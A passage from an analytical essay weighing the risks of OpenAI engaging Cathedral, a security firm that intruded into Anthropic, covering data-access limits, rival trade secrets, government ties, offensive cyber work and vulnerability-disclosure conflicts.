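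Cathedral's defenders could point out that these were one founder's mistakes, and that the company has since got results against a very difficult target. Those results show that Cathedral can find weaknesses, but not that it will be careful with what it finds.

A better reply is that OpenAI doesn't have to rely on Cathedral being careful. The Treasury bureau where Elez worked gave a DOGE employee a laptop without preventing data from leaving the bureau. OpenAI can avoid that mistake by making Cathedral's researchers work on OpenAI's computers, blocking them from copying files and recording what they open. Cathedral can also do much of the testing in disposable copies of OpenAI's systems that contain only made-up customer data.

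These limits would work only if OpenAI's internal controls do. Reuters' sources said staff could once see details of other teams' projects, and a contractor with the same access would have seen far too much. OpenAI says it now restricts sensitive work, but EconoTimes reports that Reuters' sources thought extra controls could take up engineers' time and slow the company down. In the rush of a sprint, OpenAI will be tempted to give Cathedral broad access and plan to narrow it later.

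The founders' record seems a manageable problem if Cathedral works under strict limits. It would be a good reason to choose another firm if OpenAI planned to let Cathedral take data off-site.

### A rival's secrets

Cathedral gained access to some of Anthropic's internal messages, salaries and job offers, and it now works for one of Anthropic's closest competitors. There is no evidence that it has passed anything on to OpenAI, but the concern is that it could do so accidentally. This concern is also an inference from the facts rather than a reported complaint.

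Suppose a Cathedral researcher saw what Anthropic had offered a few senior engineers. A month later, the researcher has lunch with OpenAI staff who complain about how hard it is to recruit such people. A remark like "you'd have to pay a lot more than that" would reveal something valuable. The researcher could just as easily mention by accident which experiments Anthropic had abandoned, and that could be even more valuable.

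Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, so its staff may have little to remember. Like accountants and lawyers, security firms often work for competing companies, and they would soon lose their customers if they revealed confidential information.

But Anthropic didn't choose Cathedral, whereas a company chooses its accountant and can write confidentiality into the contract. Anthropic's main protection is the bounty rules, which forbid researchers from keeping what they find, and Anthropic already accuses Cathedral of not fully following them.

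The simplest precaution would be to keep anyone who worked on the Anthropic intrusion out of the OpenAI sprint. That may be hard for a startup only months old, since those people could be its best researchers. Alternatively, an outside firm could check that Cathedral has deleted Anthropic's data, and OpenAI could forbid its own staff to ask about it. OpenAI also has reason to want these measures, since it could be sued if it received a rival's trade secrets through a contractor. Neither OpenAI nor Cathedral has announced any such precautions.

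It would also help to know when the two companies began talking. They announced the partnership seven days after the Post's article, and companies often need longer than that to agree on work this sensitive. If Cathedral was already negotiating with OpenAI while it tested Anthropic, it had a commercial reason to embarrass its future partner's rival. No public evidence suggests that this happened, and the companies could settle the question by publishing the date their talks began.

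Cathedral learned at Anthropic how ordinary business software can provide a route to a company's sensitive data. OpenAI can properly benefit from this kind of knowledge. It may use some of the same products, and Cathedral could look for similar connections at OpenAI without revealing anything it read in Anthropic's messages.

### Ties to the Trump administration

Cathedral's founders have deep ties to the administration and to national security officials, including some at the Pentagon, according to a Reuters report carried by teiss, a security news site. Kliger was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic.

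OpenAI had already gained from that conflict. On February 27, it announced a deal for the Pentagon to use its models in classified systems, hours after the government said it was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic lost its military contracts because of the designation. A critic could therefore see the partnership with Cathedral as OpenAI siding with the administration again, though no one quoted in the coverage has said this.

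A simpler explanation for the choice is that Cathedral had recently broken into a leading AI company. So had Hacktron, which has no reported ties to the administration, and OpenAI engaged both within a week. OpenAI also didn't need Cathedral to reach the Pentagon, since it had signed its own deal eight months earlier. Kliger's time in government may be directly useful, because he reportedly took part in exercises about foreign powers obtaining research from American AI companies.

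The ties could still cause trouble for OpenAI later. Anthropic's experience shows how quickly an AI company can fall out with this administration. If that happened to OpenAI, Cathedral, which has federal customers and friends at the Pentagon, would know a lot about OpenAI's defenses. Officials might ask for that information, and Cathedral would then have to choose between two important customers.

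OpenAI can reduce this risk by fixing flaws quickly, since a list of repaired flaws is of little use. It can't do much about Cathedral's general knowledge of the company, such as which teams respond slowly or which systems depend on each other, because companies reorganize far less often than they update their software. A contract can forbid Cathedral from sharing what it learns, and should probably also require it to tell OpenAI about any government request for the information, where the law allows.

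### A company that also builds offensive tools

Cathedral reportedly plans to carry out both offensive and defensive cyber operations for the US government. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest cybersecurity models for approved defenders, but Cathedral's researchers could use what they learn about those models to attack other targets.

This objection, also an inference, is weaker than it appears. Testing a company's defenses requires the same skills as breaking into it, and many good defenders have also worked on offense. The US government is a lawful customer, and OpenAI also supplies its models to the Pentagon. Cathedral was able to get into Anthropic before the partnership began, so turning it away wouldn't remove its ability to hack.

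OpenAI can also limit what Cathedral gets by running the models on its own computers, recording every session and ending access when the sprint is over. Cathedral would then gain experience but not keep the models. The objection becomes much stronger if OpenAI lets Cathedral run the models on Cathedral's machines or keep using them for other customers.

Limits on access don't resolve a conflict over flaws in other companies' software. Suppose an agent finds a serious flaw during the sprint in a file-sharing product that OpenAI uses. OpenAI would want the maker to fix it immediately, but a customer of Cathedral's offensive business would want it left unfixed, because the customer could use it to hack a foreign ministry that runs the same product. Cathedral would know about the flaw, which would be worth more to that customer if Cathedral told no one else.

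OpenAI hasn't said whether its policy on disclosing flaws in vendors' software covers flaws that Cathedral finds during the sprint, but it could easily extend the policy to them in the contract. Under those terms, OpenAI would own every finding and report it to the vendor, and Cathedral could not use or sell it.

Enforcing such a rule would be harder. Cathedral's agents might independently find the same flaw a month later while working for someone else, or Cathedral could pretend that they had. The best protection is again a quick repair, because once most users have installed the fix, it matters much less who knows about the flaw. This objection gives OpenAI a better reason to publish some of the contract than the other possible objections to Cathedral do.

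### Whether hiring intruders rewards rule-breaking

Security companies have long hired people known for breaking into systems, which is sensible because a successful intrusion is better evidence of skill than a certificate or a sales presentation. But in OpenAI's case, both firms had gone beyond what the target company said its rules allowed. OpenAI objected to Hacktron's tests on the forum, and Graham objected to Cathedral's use of third-party flaws. Other researchers may conclude that a spectacular intrusion outside the rules will win them a contract, which is worth more than the few thousand dollars paid for a careful report within the rules.

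On the other hand, real attackers ignore a bounty's scope. Both intrusions exposed dangerous routes that a researcher who strictly followed the rules would not have tried. Companies that shunned everyone who found such routes would learn about them from criminals instead. OpenAI may have found a reasonable compromise with Hacktron by refusing to pay for the forbidden part of the firm's work and then inviting it to do similar work with permission.

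That compromise depended on OpenAI knowing how Hacktron had behaved. The break-in began on the forum that Discourse hosts, but the employees' accounts were on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could check what the researchers said about those accounts against its records. rootxharsh and colleagues also reported the forum flaw before they entered employees' accounts, and they avoided reading anything sensitive.

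OpenAI has no such records of Cathedral's intrusion. Anthropic and its suppliers do, and Anthropic says Cathedral left some of its activity out of its report. The accusation may be unfair, but it matters because OpenAI needs to rely on Cathedral to report everything it touches during the sprint. Before signing, OpenAI could have asked Cathedral for the agents' full logs, with Anthropic's data removed, or asked Anthropic what it thought was missing. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did either.
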